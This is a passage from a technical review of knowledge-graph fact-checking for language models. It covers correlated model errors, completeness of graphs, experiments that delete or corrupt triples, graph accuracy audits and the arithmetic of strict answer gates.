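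Prompts with worked examples made models answering from memory look more accurate than they were. Mistral's F1 on true DBpedia triples rose to 0.89, higher than any score with retrieval, while its F1 on false triples fell to 0.20. It had mostly become more likely to answer "true", and answering "true" every time would have given an F1 of 0.92 on the true triples.

Judging a triple from memory took 0.2 to 0.4 seconds with a plain question. Judging it with retrieved text took 1.6 to 2.9 seconds, and collecting the web pages beforehand took about six minutes per triple. Fetching pages for the whole benchmark one triple at a time would take eight weeks, although a company could run many fetches in parallel.

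Shami and colleagues conclude that language models are "not sufficiently stable and reliable" for validating real graphs. The table supports this for the models they tested, which are small and now old. SHARP got better results with a larger model, but it used artificial errors, which are probably easier to catch than those in the DBpedia sample. Someone would have to test the largest current models on real errors to find out whether the conclusion still holds.

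### When a model checks the graph that checks a model

Suppose a language model has mistakenly learned that the Giants won in 2016. A company uses the model to build a graph, and the model writes a triple for the 2016 win. The company then uses the same model to audit the graph, and the model marks the triple as correct. When a user asks about the Giants, the model answers 2016 and the graph supports the answer. The answer, the triple and the audit agree because they all come from the same mistake. If a company uses models to check the graph and the graph to check models, it isn't obvious what independent evidence remains.

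A knowledge graph can itself depend on the judgment of models. *Knowledge Graph-Driven Expert-Level Reasoning for Neuroscience* (2026) describes a graph that starts with triples extracted from a textbook. Two models from different families judged each triple in the context of the book, and the builders kept the 6,157 that both approved and dropped 1,843. For these triples, the textbook supplied evidence from outside the models. Another model then proposed new triples that go beyond what the book states explicitly, and the same two judges screened them with less text to rely on. These later triples make up more than two-thirds of the 19,755 in the final graph.

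The usual reply is that a builder can keep the sources and the model families separate, though separating the sources takes some care. Shami and colleagues excluded Wikipedia when they checked triples derived from it, and Adam and Kliegr excluded it from their web searches, but pages that copy Wikipedia could still get through. SHARP removes the triple under test from what its graph tools return, but it doesn't filter Wikipedia, the web or the model's memory. Its scores therefore show that it can find a fact again, possibly in the source the graph came from. The hybrid fact-checker's FEVER score has a similar weakness. DBpedia and FEVER both derive from Wikipedia, so their agreement partly reflects their shared source.

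A model given independent documents may still rely on its memory. Adam and Kliegr designed their method to prevent this, but in one of their reports, GPT-4 accepted that bioluminescence differs from phosphorescence on the basis of a paragraph that, according to GPT-4's own output, didn't mention phosphorescence.

The evidence for separating model families is weaker still. Suppose a judge wrongly approves one false triple in ten. Two independent judges would both approve only one in a hundred, but if the second repeats half of the first one's mistakes, five in a hundred get through. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent for random choice. Models from the same company agreed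 more often, but accurate models from different companies also shared many errors. More accurate models may therefore be less independent as checks on each other.

Other tests also found that models tend to make the same mistakes. *Hidden Clones* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, found an error correlation of 0.67 between models in the same family and 0.53 between models in different families. It estimated that 17 models were worth fewer than three independent voters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models got 84.3 percent of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5 percent. Weak models in the vote may explain part of that gap, but the models also shared errors. When they got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time.

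In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) tested the reply more directly, using 300 text claims with fixed evidence. In their procedure, two roles propose quotations for or against a claim, and a program checks that the quotations are genuine. An auditor then judges what each quotation establishes, without knowing which side it was meant to support. Changing the auditor's model family did not make the verdicts correct more often or more independent of an ordinary single judge's. Replacing a judge's verdict with the procedure's, whenever the procedure reached one, improved every judge's results by 3 to 10 points. But when given only unrelated passages, the judges and the procedure still reached verdicts on 7 to 14 percent of the claims.

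In FactCheck, too, retrieving text helped more than adding models to a vote. On FactBench, retrieval raised Qwen's F1 on true triples from 0.55 to 0.89, while a vote after retrieval did no better than the best single model. On DBpedia's real errors, neither helped much. The reply therefore holds better for sources than for model families. Someone auditing a graph that models built from a textbook would do better to check it against a second book than to add a third model, and to save the relevant passage with each triple so that a person can read it.

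## Does absence from the graph count against a claim?

A missing triple counts against a claim only to the extent that the graph would have contained it if the claim were true. A league's list of champions almost certainly has every winner, so the absence of a claimed win is strong evidence that it didn't happen. But an editor may have entered only one child of an obscure painter, so the absence of a second is weak evidence that there wasn't one. A checker can't tell from the triples alone whether a list is complete.

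### Two worlds with the same graph

Take the 2014 triple out of the example graph, so that it holds only Lou Seal's team and its wins in 2010 and 2012, and suppose a model claims that the Giants won in 2014. Li and Song consider every rule that keeps or rejects such a claim using only the question, the claim and the visible evidence. Their theorem states that no such rule can both keep every true claim that is missing from the evidence and reject every false claim that the evidence doesn't support. The proof is short:

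1. Imagine a world in which the Giants won in 2014 and an editor forgot to enter the win.
2. Imagine another world in which they didn't win in 2014, so there was nothing to enter.
3. The visible graph, the question and the claim are the same in both worlds. The rule therefore has identical inputs and must make the same decision.
4. If it keeps the claim, it releases a falsehood in the world without the win. If it rejects the claim, it blocks a truth in the world with the forgotten win.

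Choosing at random whether to keep the claim doesn't help. A rule that keeps it with probability $q$ is wrong with probability $1-q$ in the world with the forgotten win and $q$ in the world without it. The two error rates sum to 1, so lowering one raises the other.

The limit comes from a lack of information. Searching the same evidence faster or matching words to relations better can't distinguish two worlds that produce identical evidence. New evidence can distinguish them, which is why some checkers search the web when the graph has nothing. The soft-grounding formula has the same limit, since it gives the 2014 claim the same probability in both worlds.

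Li and Song accept hard rules when someone has certified that the relation is complete, when the snapshot holds everything the task needs, when the system consults an outside authority, or when the rule enforces format or safety instead of truth. A certificate of completeness rules out the possibility that a claim is true but missing from the graph. If the list of wins is complete, for example, the absence of 2014 can't be an editor's omission.

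The theorem shows that a rule must fail in one of the two worlds, but not how common each world is. If a graph lacks one win in a thousand, a rule that rejects every unlisted win will rarely block a true claim. The theorem therefore gives builders a reason to measure how complete the graph is, and the result may still favor a strict gate.

### How much a missing triple should count

Suppose a claim has probability $p$ of being true before the check, the graph covers a share $c$ of the true facts of that kind, and false claims never appear in it. A true claim is then missing with probability $1-c$, and a false one is always missing. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a missing claim is true is

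$$\frac{p(1-c)}{p(1-c) + (1-p)}$$

If a model is right about prize winners 80 percent of the time and the graph lists 95 percent of the winners, a missing triple lowers the probability that the model's claim is true from 80 to 17 percent, and blocking the claim is reasonable. But coverage can be far lower. *Predicting Completeness in Knowledge Bases* (Galárraga, Razniewski and colleagues, 2016) reports that DBpedia contained only 6 of the 35 winners of the Dijkstra Prize, an award in computer science. At that coverage, a missing triple lowers the probability only from 80 to 77 percent, so a gate that blocks such claims will block about three true claims for every false one.

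A relation with a single value, such as place of birth, needs different treatment. If the graph records a person's birthplace, a claim that names another city conflicts with it. If the graph records none, true and false claims about the birthplace are equally absent, so the gap is not evidence against either. Galárraga and colleagues cite a finding by Google that 71 percent of the people in Freebase had no recorded place of birth. In 2016, Wikidata had the father of only 2 percent of the people in it. These figures are about ten years old, and a builder would need current ones for each relation. An average for the whole graph would be little use, because a single graph can list every country's capital and hardly anyone's father.

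### Why long chains fail more often

Many claims need several triples, and a strict gate blocks the claim if any of them is missing. Li and Song express this as a bound. If the gate can keep a correct answer only when the evidence contains at least one complete path to it, then

$$\Pr(\text{answer kept}) \le \Pr(\text{evidence contains a complete path})$$

When only one path exists, and the system finds each of its $k$ triples independently with probability $c$, the right-hand side is $c^k$. With $c = 0.9$, the system finds a single triple 90 percent of the time, a complete chain of two 81 percent of the time and a complete chain of three 72.9 percent of the time. A strict gate on this graph would therefore block more than a quarter of the true answers that need three triples, even though the graph has 90 percent of the facts. It may block even more of them, because it can also fail to link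 a name or match a relation.

An answer is more likely to be reachable if more than one path leads to it. With two separate three-triple paths, the probability that at least one is complete is $1-(1-0.729)^2$, or about 0.93. If both paths start with the same triple, such as the one from Lou Seal to the Giants, the probability falls to about 0.87, because both paths break if that triple is missing.

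Real gaps are rarely independent. If the system fails to link "Lou Seal" to a node, it loses every triple about him at once. An old snapshot lacks everything recent, and a graph may lack a relation altogether. Gaps also cluster around obscure subjects. Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues (2023) give several causes of incompleteness in *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases*, a survey of how to tell where a graph is complete. Sources have gaps, many documents are hard to reach, extraction programs miss facts in the text, and editors have limited time. All of these are likely to leave more gaps for a minor local politician than for a president.

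Correlated gaps can make the average look better while making the worst cases worse. Suppose a graph contains everything about 90 percent of people and nothing about the rest. Each triple is present with probability 0.9, but a three-triple chain about one person is complete 90 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent if the gaps were independent. A strict gate still blocks every true claim about the missing people, and alternative paths can't help because they are missing too. A builder who tests the gate only on well-known people would miss this problem.

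### When a gap is informative

The best reason to treat a gap as evidence is an explicit statement that a list is complete. Razniewski and colleagues define a completeness statement as one that gives a pattern of triples and asserts that the graph contains every true triple matching it. The pattern might be every triple with the Giants as subject and "won World Series of" as relation. If someone attaches that statement to the full example graph, a checker can refute the 2016 claim and confirm that the Giants last won in 2014.

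People already publish statements of this kind. The survey shows a Wikipedia list of Argentine Nobel laureates and an IMDb cast list, both marked complete, and Wikidata lets editors record that a relation has no value for an entity. The approach works for the member states of the United Nations, because everyone can agree on what belongs in the list, but it fails for hobbies. Albert Einstein played the violin, but whether walking was also a hobby is a matter of taste, so nobody can certify that a list of his hobbies is complete.

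A published total can serve the same purpose. If a graph has 218 winners of the Nobel Prize in Physics and a reliable source gives 218 as the total, a claim that names anyone else is false. If the graph has fewer entries than the total, the difference shows how many are missing but not which ones. In an example from the survey, Marie Curie received 37 awards and the graph has two, so coverage is about 5 percent. That is a good reason not to block a claim that she won another award, but it doesn't show whether the claim is true.

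The partial completeness assumption is that if a graph gives at least one object for a subject and relation, it gives them all. It needs no outside statement. AMIE, a program that mines if-then rules from graphs, uses the assumption to score its rules. For example, suppose the rule that people live where their spouses live makes 100 predictions. Of these, 40 match the graph, 30 are for people with a different recorded home, and 30 are for people with no recorded home. If every unconfirmed prediction counts as an error, the rule scores 40 percent. Under the assumption, the 30 people with no recorded home don't count, so the score rises to 40 out of 70, or 57 percent.

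The assumption is safe for relations with a single value. If the graph has JaMarcus Russell's city of birth, it has the only one there is. The assumption can fail when a relation has several values. Galárraga and colleagues point out that if a graph has only one of Barack Obama's two children, the assumption wrongly implies that the list is complete. Similarly, if the 2014 triple is removed from the example graph, the wins in 2010 and 2012 remain, so a checker using the assumption takes the list as complete and rejects the true claim about 2014. On the full graph, the same checker correctly rejects a claim of a win in 2016.

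Galárraga and colleagues tried to learn where a graph is complete. They collected judgments from crowd workers and used AMIE to find patterns that predict them. The signals included fame, defined as being among the 5 percent of entities with the most facts, whether a list had changed between versions of the graph, what other facts the graph had about the person, and which classes the person belonged to. According to the survey, the combined method reached F1 scores between 90 and 100 percent on nine of the ten relations tested. The exception was marriage, because it is hard to predict whether the graph is missing a spouse. Nationality was easy because people usually have only one. Fame alone was a precise signal, but it missed most of the complete lists and can't help with obscure people, for whom help is most needed.

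For whole classes, such as all the paintings by one artist, some estimators borrow from ecology. A biologist marks some of the fish in a pond, releases them and makes a second catch. The share of marked fish in the second catch gives an estimate of the total. For a graph that volunteers edit, each edit counts as a catch. If the graph has $D$ members of a class, and editors touched $n$ of them during some period, $f_1$ of them only once, the estimated true total is

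$$\hat{N} = \frac{D}{1 - f_1/n}$$

Suppose a graph has 900 members of a class, and editors touched 200 of them, 20 only once. The estimated total is 1,000, so coverage is about 90 percent. If editors had touched all 200 only once, the formula would give an infinite total, because new members would seem to keep turning up. In tests on Wikidata, these estimators converged to the true number for five of eight classes. They go wrong when one contributor adds a long list at once, because that creates many members with only one edit each. Razniewski and colleagues also warn that few classes have a known true total, which makes the estimators hard to test.

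Even a good estimate gives only a share, which can serve as the $c$ in the formula above and help set how heavily a soft check penalizes a gap. Unlike a certified list, it can't support a guarantee about any particular claim.

### What happens when researchers delete facts

Several groups have measured how missing facts affect language models that use a graph to answer questions, by deleting facts from the graph and asking the same questions again. These systems write answers instead of gating them, so the results don't directly measure how many true claims a gate would block.

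Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Knowledge Graph Based Retrieval Augmented Generation Methods under Knowledge Incompleteness*, tested three systems on questions about Freebase. They deleted 5, 10 or 20 percent of the triples at random. In a separate test, they found the shortest paths from the subject of each question to its answer, picked one at random and deleted one triple from it. They also ran each system with no graph at all. The table gives the average share of the correct answers that each system produced on WebQSP, the simpler of the two question sets:

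| System | Full graph | 20% of triples deleted | One path broken | No graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoG | 76.8% | 72.2% | 65.4% | 50.5% |
| ToG | 44.2% | 41.6% | 38.3% | 34.6% |
| G-Retriever | 53.4% | 50.9% | 49.4% | 29.7% |

An incomplete graph was still much better than none. Randomly deleting a fifth of the triples lowered RoG's score by only about 6 percent. If each question had depended on a single triple, RoG would have lost a fifth of the answers that came from the graph. Some questions probably had other paths to the answer, and the model could supply some answers from memory. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but memory could account for a good deal, since RoG's score with no graph was about two-thirds of its score with the full one. A strict gate would not have let the model fill gaps from memory.

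Deleting triples at random can also make a question impossible to answer from the graph, and a wrong answer is then no evidence about the system's reasoning. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks Knowledge Graph based RAG?*, criticize earlier tests for this and present BRINK, a benchmark meant to avoid this problem. They used AMIE to find rules in three graphs, then deleted only facts that a rule could recover from the triples that remained. For example, they could delete the triple stating that Jaxon Bieber is Justin Bieber's brother if the graph still showed that the two have the same father. They also replaced the names of people and things with random numbers, so that a model couldn't answer from memory.

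All six main systems became worse at recovering the deleted answers. Systems trained on the graph, such as RoG, lost less than those that only prompted a language model. Zhou and colleagues also adapted a seventh system, Generate-on-Graph, which was designed for incomplete graphs. On a graph of family relations, it gave at least one correct answer to 60 percent of the questions with the full graph and 58 percent with the incomplete one. Many questions have several correct answers, so a system can get a question right by this measure without recovering the deleted answer. Among the questions Generate-on-Graph got right, the share in which it named the answer whose triple was deleted fell from 96 percent with the full graph to 28 percent with the incomplete one.

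When a fact was missing, Generate-on-Graph tended to get it from the language model, which no longer worked once numbers replaced the names. Restoring the names raised scores across the systems, but using official Freebase codes, which are as opaque as random numbers, did not. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models rely heavily on memory. That is probably right, although names also show what kind of thing a node is, which would help a model reason even about people absent from its training data. For checking, it matters whether a model is using the graph or its memory, because an answer from memory gives no independent support to a claim by the same model.

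About 70 percent of the failures happened because the system never found the remaining path, and the other 30 percent because the model misused a path it had. In one case, the model answered "Marriage" when asked who Ian Holm's spouse was, even though the system had retrieved a triple linking him to Penelope Wilton as his spouse.

To check the questions, Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-4o the right path and the rule, and it answered at least 90 percent of the questions correctly on all three graphs. But some of the rules are weak, because AMIE kept any rule that the graph confirmed at least 30 percent of the time. A model might reasonably decline to draw an inference from a weak rule, which counts as a failure in BRINK but could be the right decision in a fact-checker. The main systems also ran on Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, and newer models would probably do better.

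Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *MissDiag*, asked which missing facts matter most. They gave 13 systems a small graph for each of 1,050 questions, then removed up to 30 percent of its edges in different ways. In one version they removed edges at or near the answer, and in another they removed edges that touched the subject of the question but not the answer. The table shows the change in F1, in points, for five of the systems:

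| System | F1 with all edges | Random edges removed | Edges near the subject removed | Edges near the answer removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSM | 46.7 | −3.0 | +24.1 | −12.1 |
| ReaRev | 80.8 | −4.5 | +1.2 | −11.9 |
| KG-GPT | 45.7 | −7.0 | −4.2 | −10.3 |
| Generate-on-Graph | 81.7 | −12.1 | −2.3 | −19.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted directly | 85.3 | −11.1 | −3.0 | −21.3 |

Removing edges near the answer lowered every system's score the most, by 10.3 to 21.3 points. Removing edges near the subject did little harm, and some systems improved, apparently because they had fewer irrelevant facts to process. Averaged over all four kinds of removal, NSM would appear to benefit from an incomplete graph, even though it loses 12 points when the edges needed to reach the answer are missing.

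Removing edges near the answer also did more harm when the graph was small. The four language models that Wang and colleagues prompted directly lost an average of 26.7 points on questions with small graphs and 7.4 on those with large ones. They lost 30.2 points on questions with several answers and 14.4 on those with one. A small graph offers fewer alternative paths, which fits the coverage bound and suggests that missing edges do the most harm on sparsely covered subjects. The four models are small and were released in 2024. They could see the names, so memory may have reduced some of these losses.

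### Filling gaps with facts from text

Another option is to add the triples a checker needs but the graph lacks. *No Need to Be a Know-It-All*, a 2026 conference paper by Qudus, Pokharel and colleagues, does this for path-based checkers, which judge a triple by the other paths that connect its subject and object. If a graph lacks the triple for Edith and Otto Frank's marriage, for instance, a path through their daughter Anne is evidence for it. In the paper's example, the graph has nodes for the family but no marriage or parent links, so a checker finds no evidence for the marriage. The Wikipedia article on Edith Frank contains the missing facts.

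The system, SHALLKNOW, collects the Wikipedia articles about the entities in the claims to be checked, and the articles those link to. A language model condenses each article into a plain paragraph, and a program replaces pronouns with names. Two smaller models then extract triples. If they find fewer than two triples for every three sentences in the article, the language model extracts more and may invent new relation names. A filter removes duplicate triples and those that break the graph's rules on classes. The full run took about 85 hours for 3,238 entities.

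Qudus and colleagues reported results as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a checker scores a randomly chosen true claim higher than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it measures how well a checker ranks claims but not how many true claims a particular gate would block.

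The largest gain was 0.24, for the checker COPAAL on the FAVEL-DS test set, where the added triples raised its score from 0.51, which is close to guessing, to 0.75. Few other gains came close, and the median across all ten checkers and three test sets was about 0.04. The strongest checker on FAVEL-DS, FAVEL, rose from 0.72 to 0.79. On another test set, BPDP, several checkers stayed at about 0.5. The technique is most useful where the original graph is sparse and the checker makes good use of paths.

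Some of the added triples are wrong. Two experts judged a random sample of 100 triples that used the graph's existing relations and another 100 that used new ones, and found 86 and 89 percent correct, respectively. If those samples are representative, about 18,000 of the roughly 133,000 triples left after filtering are false. Errors also compound along a path, as gaps do. If each added triple has a 0.86 probability of being correct, independently of the others, a path of three has only about a 64 percent chance of being entirely correct.

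The extra triples raised the scores of true claims more than they lowered the scores of false ones. Qudus and colleagues expected this, because graphs and encyclopedias seldom record that something is false. SHALLKNOW therefore reduces the number of true claims that lack support, but does much less to expose false ones. An extracted triple may also restate the claim under test, in which case the checker is relying on Wikipedia.

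A wrong triple only shifts a score in a soft check, but a strict gate that accepted SHALLKNOW's triples would pass each false one as a fact. A builder who wants both should keep the extracted triples separate from the reviewed graph, link them to their source text, and use them only to decide which unsupported claims to check again.

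## What happens when the graph is wrong or out of date?

Even a human-reviewed graph contains some false triples and some outdated ones. If a model gives the right answer and the graph has a wrong one, a strict gate blocks the model's answer, and a contradiction check often does too. How often this happens depends on how accurate the graph and the model are, and on whether they tend to make the same mistakes.

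### How accurate real graphs are

A graph's accuracy is the share of its triples that are true. Large graphs have far too many triples for people to check them all, so researchers have people judge a sample. Marchesin and Silvello (2025), in *Credible Intervals for Knowledge Graph Accuracy Estimation*, use samples from three real graphs:

| Graph | Triples judged | Share correct | Who judged them |
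|---|---|---|---|
| YAGO2 | 1,386 | 99% | Crowd workers |
| NELL | 1,860, all about sports | 91% | Crowd workers |
| DBpedia, 2015 version | 9,344 | 85% | At least three lay workers per triple, with more weight for reliable workers |

The YAGO and DBpedia samples come from the FactCheck benchmark. NELL was a Carnegie Mellon program that extracted facts from the web every day between 2010 and 2018, according to *Uncertainty Management in the Construction of Knowledge Graphs* (2024). All three samples come from old versions, so they are only a rough guide to graphs in use today. The DBpedia figure may not hold for obscure subjects, because *Utility-Oriented Knowledge Graph Accuracy Estimation with Limited Annotations* (Marchesin, Silvello and Alonso, 2024) gave priority to facts that applications are likely to need. The paper also tested language models as judges and found that they overestimated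 the graph's accuracy.

*A Review of Relational Machine Learning for Knowledge Graphs* (2015) gives earlier accuracy estimates of over 95 percent for YAGO2, consistent with the crowd workers' figure, and 99 percent for Freebase.

Figures for companies' own graphs are harder to find. Annotators checking triples from Heo and colleagues' Korean company graph judged about a quarter of them false, but those triples may not have been a random sample.

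A company could measure the accuracy of its own graph without much work. In the procedure that Marchesin and Silvello study, people judge triples in small batches and stop once the margin of error is within five percentage points. Identifying an entity takes longer than checking a fact about it (they assume 45 seconds and 25 seconds), so the procedure picks entities first and then takes up to three triples about each. In repeated simulations on the DBpedia sample, this took an average of about 222 triples and two and a half hours of work. *KGEval* (2016) recommends measuring accuracy separately for each relation, which is more useful to a gate than an overall average. A builder would have to repeat the audit for every relation that matters, but that would still take only a few days.

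Recent studies of Wikidata cover only parts of it. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which uses obscure facts to estimate the size of language models, includes an audit of 557 questions based on Wikidata. Some answers were wrong. For example, Wikidata gave 2015 as the founding year of Makran Medical College, while Wikipedia gave 2017, and Wikidata credited a Giacometti sculpture to the foundry that cast it. Another answer was out of date, placing the streaming company Roku in Los Gatos after its 2019 move to San Jose. A few answers reflected one side of a territorial dispute. Reliability also varied by relation. In web checks, every river mouth was correct, but the share of correct answers for film directors ranged from 67 to 100 percent.

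*Diagnosing and Mitigating Semantic Inconsistencies in Wikidata's Classification Hierarchy* (Zhao and Takeda, 2025) confirms classification errors in several domains and attributes them partly to Wikidata's loose editorial policy. Adam and Kliegr cite a finding that over a million Wikidata statements (0.24 percent) give one of several values for a relation but lack a required qualifier, an extra detail such as a date. These statements are good candidates for review, though they are not necessarily false.

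In the largest recent check, *Validating DBpedia Triple Sets for Natural Language Generation*, Andrade, Mille and colleagues (2026) tested about 600,000 DBpedia triples for consistency, not truth. They compared the classes of each subject and object with the classes that the relation expects. For the thousand most important entities, an average of 14 percent of triples per subject area had a conflict. One such triple gave "Baghdad" as a medieval physician's occupation. Another was a sensible triple about who founded a company, which failed because the relation expects an "agent" and the graph lists the founder as a "person", so the fault lay in the class definitions.

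In the same study, only 13 percent of those triples had complete and matching class information. Most of the rest had no conflict because a class was undefined, usually in the definition of the relation, so a contradiction check based on classes would have little information to use. Filtering out doubtful triples helps. With some definitions repaired, the filter reached 98 percent precision against human annotations, but it lost about a quarter of the good triples, and a strict gate would then block true claims that depend on them.

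### Why a better model makes the graph a worse judge

Take a question with one correct answer, such as a person's city of birth, and a gate that releases the model's answer only if it matches the graph's. Suppose the graph is right 95 percent of the time and the model 90 percent. Assume also that their errors are independent and never coincide, so that when both are wrong they give different wrong answers. For 10,000 questions, the results are:

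| Case | Model right 90% of the time | Model right 97% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Both right, answer released | 8,550 | 9,215 |
| Model wrong, answer blocked | 1,000 | 300 |
| Model right but graph wrong, answer blocked | 450 | 485 |
| Share of blocked answers that were right | 31% | 62% |

With the weaker model, 31 percent of rejections hit correct answers. With the better model, 62 percent do, even though nobody has changed the graph. The gate blocks about as many right answers as before, because that number depends mostly on the graph's errors, but it has far fewer wrong answers left to catch. If $g$ is the graph's accuracy and $m$ the model's, the share of rejections that hit correct answers is

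$$\frac{m(1-g)}{1-gm}$$

This share passes one half when $m$ exceeds $1/(2-g)$, which for a 95 percent accurate graph is about 95.2 percent. The next table gives the share for other accuracies:

| Graph accuracy | Model 90% | Model 97% | Model 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99%, as in the YAGO sample | 8% | 24% | 50% |
| 95% | 31% | 62% | 83% |
| 85%, as in the DBpedia sample | 57% | 83% | 94% |

A graph of fixed quality becomes a less reliable check as models improve. The consequences depend on how the gate handles a conflict. If it replaces the model's value with the graph's, and the graph is right 95 percent of the time, the output is also right 95 percent of the time, whichever model wrote the draft. That raises accuracy by five points for a model that is right 90 percent of the time and lowers it by two points for one that is right 97 percent of the time.

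A gate that only withholds answers can still be worth having. Under these assumptions, every answer it releases is correct, and with the better model it blocks 485 right answers to stop 300 wrong ones. That is worthwhile if releasing a wrong answer does more than about 1.6 times as much harm as withholding a right one, as it surely would in a hospital. But users shouldn't read a block as evidence that the model was wrong, since most of the blocked answers were right.

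Accuracy also varies by subject, which the averages don't show. A model that is right 97 percent of the time about famous people may do much worse on minor ones, where even a mediocre graph could be more accurate. A builder would need to know the accuracy of both the model and the graph for each kind of question.

### When both repeat one error

The assumption that the model and the graph never make the same error overstates how well the gate works. Suppose the weaker model repeats half of the graph's errors and everything else in the example stays the same. The model then gives the same false answer as the graph to 250 of the 500 questions that the graph gets wrong, and the gate releases all 250. It now blocks 1,200 answers instead of 1,450, and only 19 percent of the blocked answers are right. Both changes look like improvements, but the gate now releases 250 false answers where before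 it released none. Someone who monitored only the rate of disagreement between model and graph would see it fall and might conclude that quality had risen.

A model and a knowledge graph are likely to share errors when they share sources. DBpedia draws on Wikipedia, as did early versions of YAGO, and Wikidata imports a substantial amount from it. Hogan, Vrandečić and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models, Knowledge Graphs and Search Engines*, note that developers also often train language models on the whole of Wikipedia. If a Wikipedia article gives the wrong year of birth, the model may learn that year and the graph may import it, in which case the check will pass.

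Adding a second graph may not help if it draws on the first. *YAGO 4.5* (2023) presents a recent version of YAGO as a clean subset of Wikidata, so a claim that matches both may have only one source. The cleaning removes structural faults such as redundant classes, but it can miss a wrong founding year that satisfies every rule.

### Tests on deliberately altered graphs

Researchers can test how many errors a system tolerates by damaging its graph on purpose. Sui, He and colleagues (2025) did this in *Can Knowledge Graphs Make Large Language Models More Trustworthy?*, using questions that need a paragraph-long answer, such as why Richard Nixon chose to resign. Their system retrieves DBpedia facts within two steps of the entities named in the question and adds them to the model's prompt as separate triples, paths or a connected piece of the graph (a subgraph).

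They scored the answers in two ways. FActScore splits an answer into single facts and gives the share that Wikipedia supports, and SAFE does the same with Google searches. These are GPT-4o's scores before any alteration:

| Material in the prompt | FActScore | SAFE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 82.5% |
| Wikipedia documents | 69.5% | 87.4% |
| Separate triples | 72.5% | 89.2% |
| Paths | 75.6% | 90.2% |
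| Subgraph | 75.3% | 90.8% |

The graph raised scores by 17 to 20 points when answers were checked against Wikipedia, and by seven to eight points when SAFE checked them against the web, though SAFE left less room for improvement. Since DBpedia comes from Wikipedia, part of the larger gain may reflect the shared source.

Sui and colleagues then altered a growing share of the edges in four ways. The example graph shows what each does:

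- Relation swapping exchanges the relations of two triples, so that Lou Seal "won World Series of" the Giants.
- Relation replacement substitutes a similar but wrong relation, such as "lost World Series of" for "won World Series of".
- Edge rewiring changes the object, so that Lou Seal becomes the Dodgers' mascot.
- Edge deletion removes the triple.

Scores fell as more of the graph's edges were altered. With triples or paths in the prompt, the graph no longer helped by the time half of the edges were altered, and answers became worse than those of a model that reasoned step by step without a graph. Replacing relations did more harm, and the graph then helped only while fewer than 40 percent of the edges were wrong. Subgraphs were the most robust throughout, perhaps because the model can compare a false triple with the intact ones around it.

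Sui and colleagues consider it unlikely that a graph such as Wikidata would ever be half wrong, and the audits contain no evidence to the contrary. But the model they found to be tolerant of errors can ignore a triple that looks odd, while a strict gate has to act on every triple it finds. By the arithmetic above, if 10 percent of the graph's triples were wrong and the model were right 90 percent of the time, 47 percent of the gate's rejections would be of correct answers.

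Random alterations may also be easier to ignore than real errors. *SWORD* (2026), a test of whether language models reject false versions of Wikidata facts, found that random swaps tend to produce obvious nonsense, while swaps that take the relation into account are more plausible. An outdated fact, such as a company's former headquarters, is more plausible still. The 50 percent figure is therefore probably too optimistic for errors in real graphs. It also comes from models from 2024 or earlier, so it may not apply to current ones.

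### Graphs that language models build

Language models have made it much easier to build a graph from documents, but the result can be far less accurate than the public graphs. In *GraphMERT*, Belova, Xiao and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of building a graph from medical papers about diabetes. One used Qwen3-32B, a general-purpose language model with 32 billion parameters. The other used GraphMERT, a model with only 80 million parameters that they trained on the papers and a small expert-curated graph.

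Qwen's graph had a FActScore of 40.2 percent, and GraphMERT's had 69.8 percent. Automatic cleaning raised the scores to 55.6 and 76.9 percent. Qwen's triples also fitted the ontology less well, with a validity score of 43.0 percent against 68.7 percent for GraphMERT's. Belova and colleagues attribute Qwen's lower scores to the language model's sensitivity to the wording of the prompt, its shallow knowledge of the field and its tendency to invent relations. They advise against using graphs built by language models in medicine, law and other fields where errors do serious harm.

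The GraphMERT paper promotes its own system and compares it with one language model in one field. Other combinations have done better, such as SHALLKNOW, with 86 to 89 percent of its sampled triples correct. Still, the GraphMERT results are a strong reason to measure a model-built graph's accuracy before trusting it. Even GraphMERT's cleaned graph would be a poor basis for a strict gate. If its FActScore were its accuracy on single-valued facts, most rejected answers would be correct once the model being checked was right more than 81 percent of the time.

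The gate is also likely to miss errors in such a graph if the same model built the graph and writes the answers. GraphMERT links each triple to its source sentence, so an editor can at least check the wording. A language model that writes triples from memory can't provide that link.

### Asking a live source

A stored copy of a graph starts to go out of date the day someone makes it, so one remedy is to query a live graph each time. Google's DataGemma, released in September 2024, was an early attempt to do this for statistics. In *Knowing When to Ask*, Radhakrishnan, Chen and colleagues (2024) connected Google's open Gemma models to Data Commons, a Google project that gathers public statistics from census bureaus, the United Nations and hundreds of other sources into one graph. At the time, the graph had over 2.5 trillion triples, but its coverage was uneven, with more than 180,000 statistical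 variables for the United States as a whole, fewer for other rich countries and fewer still elsewhere.

In the method closest to a fact check, the model answers as usual but writes a short question next to each statistic. If it gives a number for car thefts in Palo Alto, it also writes "How many auto thefts in Palo Alto?" A program identifies the statistic and the place in that question, fits them to a fixed template and fetches the value from Data Commons. The user sees the model's number and the retrieved one side by side, with the source. The system doesn't choose between them or block the model's number.

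The test used 101 questions written by hand. The results count only statistics for which Data Commons returned a value:

| Result | Smaller model (366 values) | Larger model (114 values) |
|---|---|---|
| Data Commons value correct | 57.7% | 58.8% |
| Model's own value correct | 4.9% | 16.7% |
| Both correct | 2.2% | 9.7% |
| Both wrong | 32.5% | 27.2% |

Data Commons was right far more often than the models, but it was wrong or irrelevant about four times in ten. *Knowing When to Ask* attributes most of these failures to the lookup, which often returned a related statistic when the right one was missing. Even if that statistic is correct, it doesn't answer the question, and its official source makes the wrong answer more convincing.

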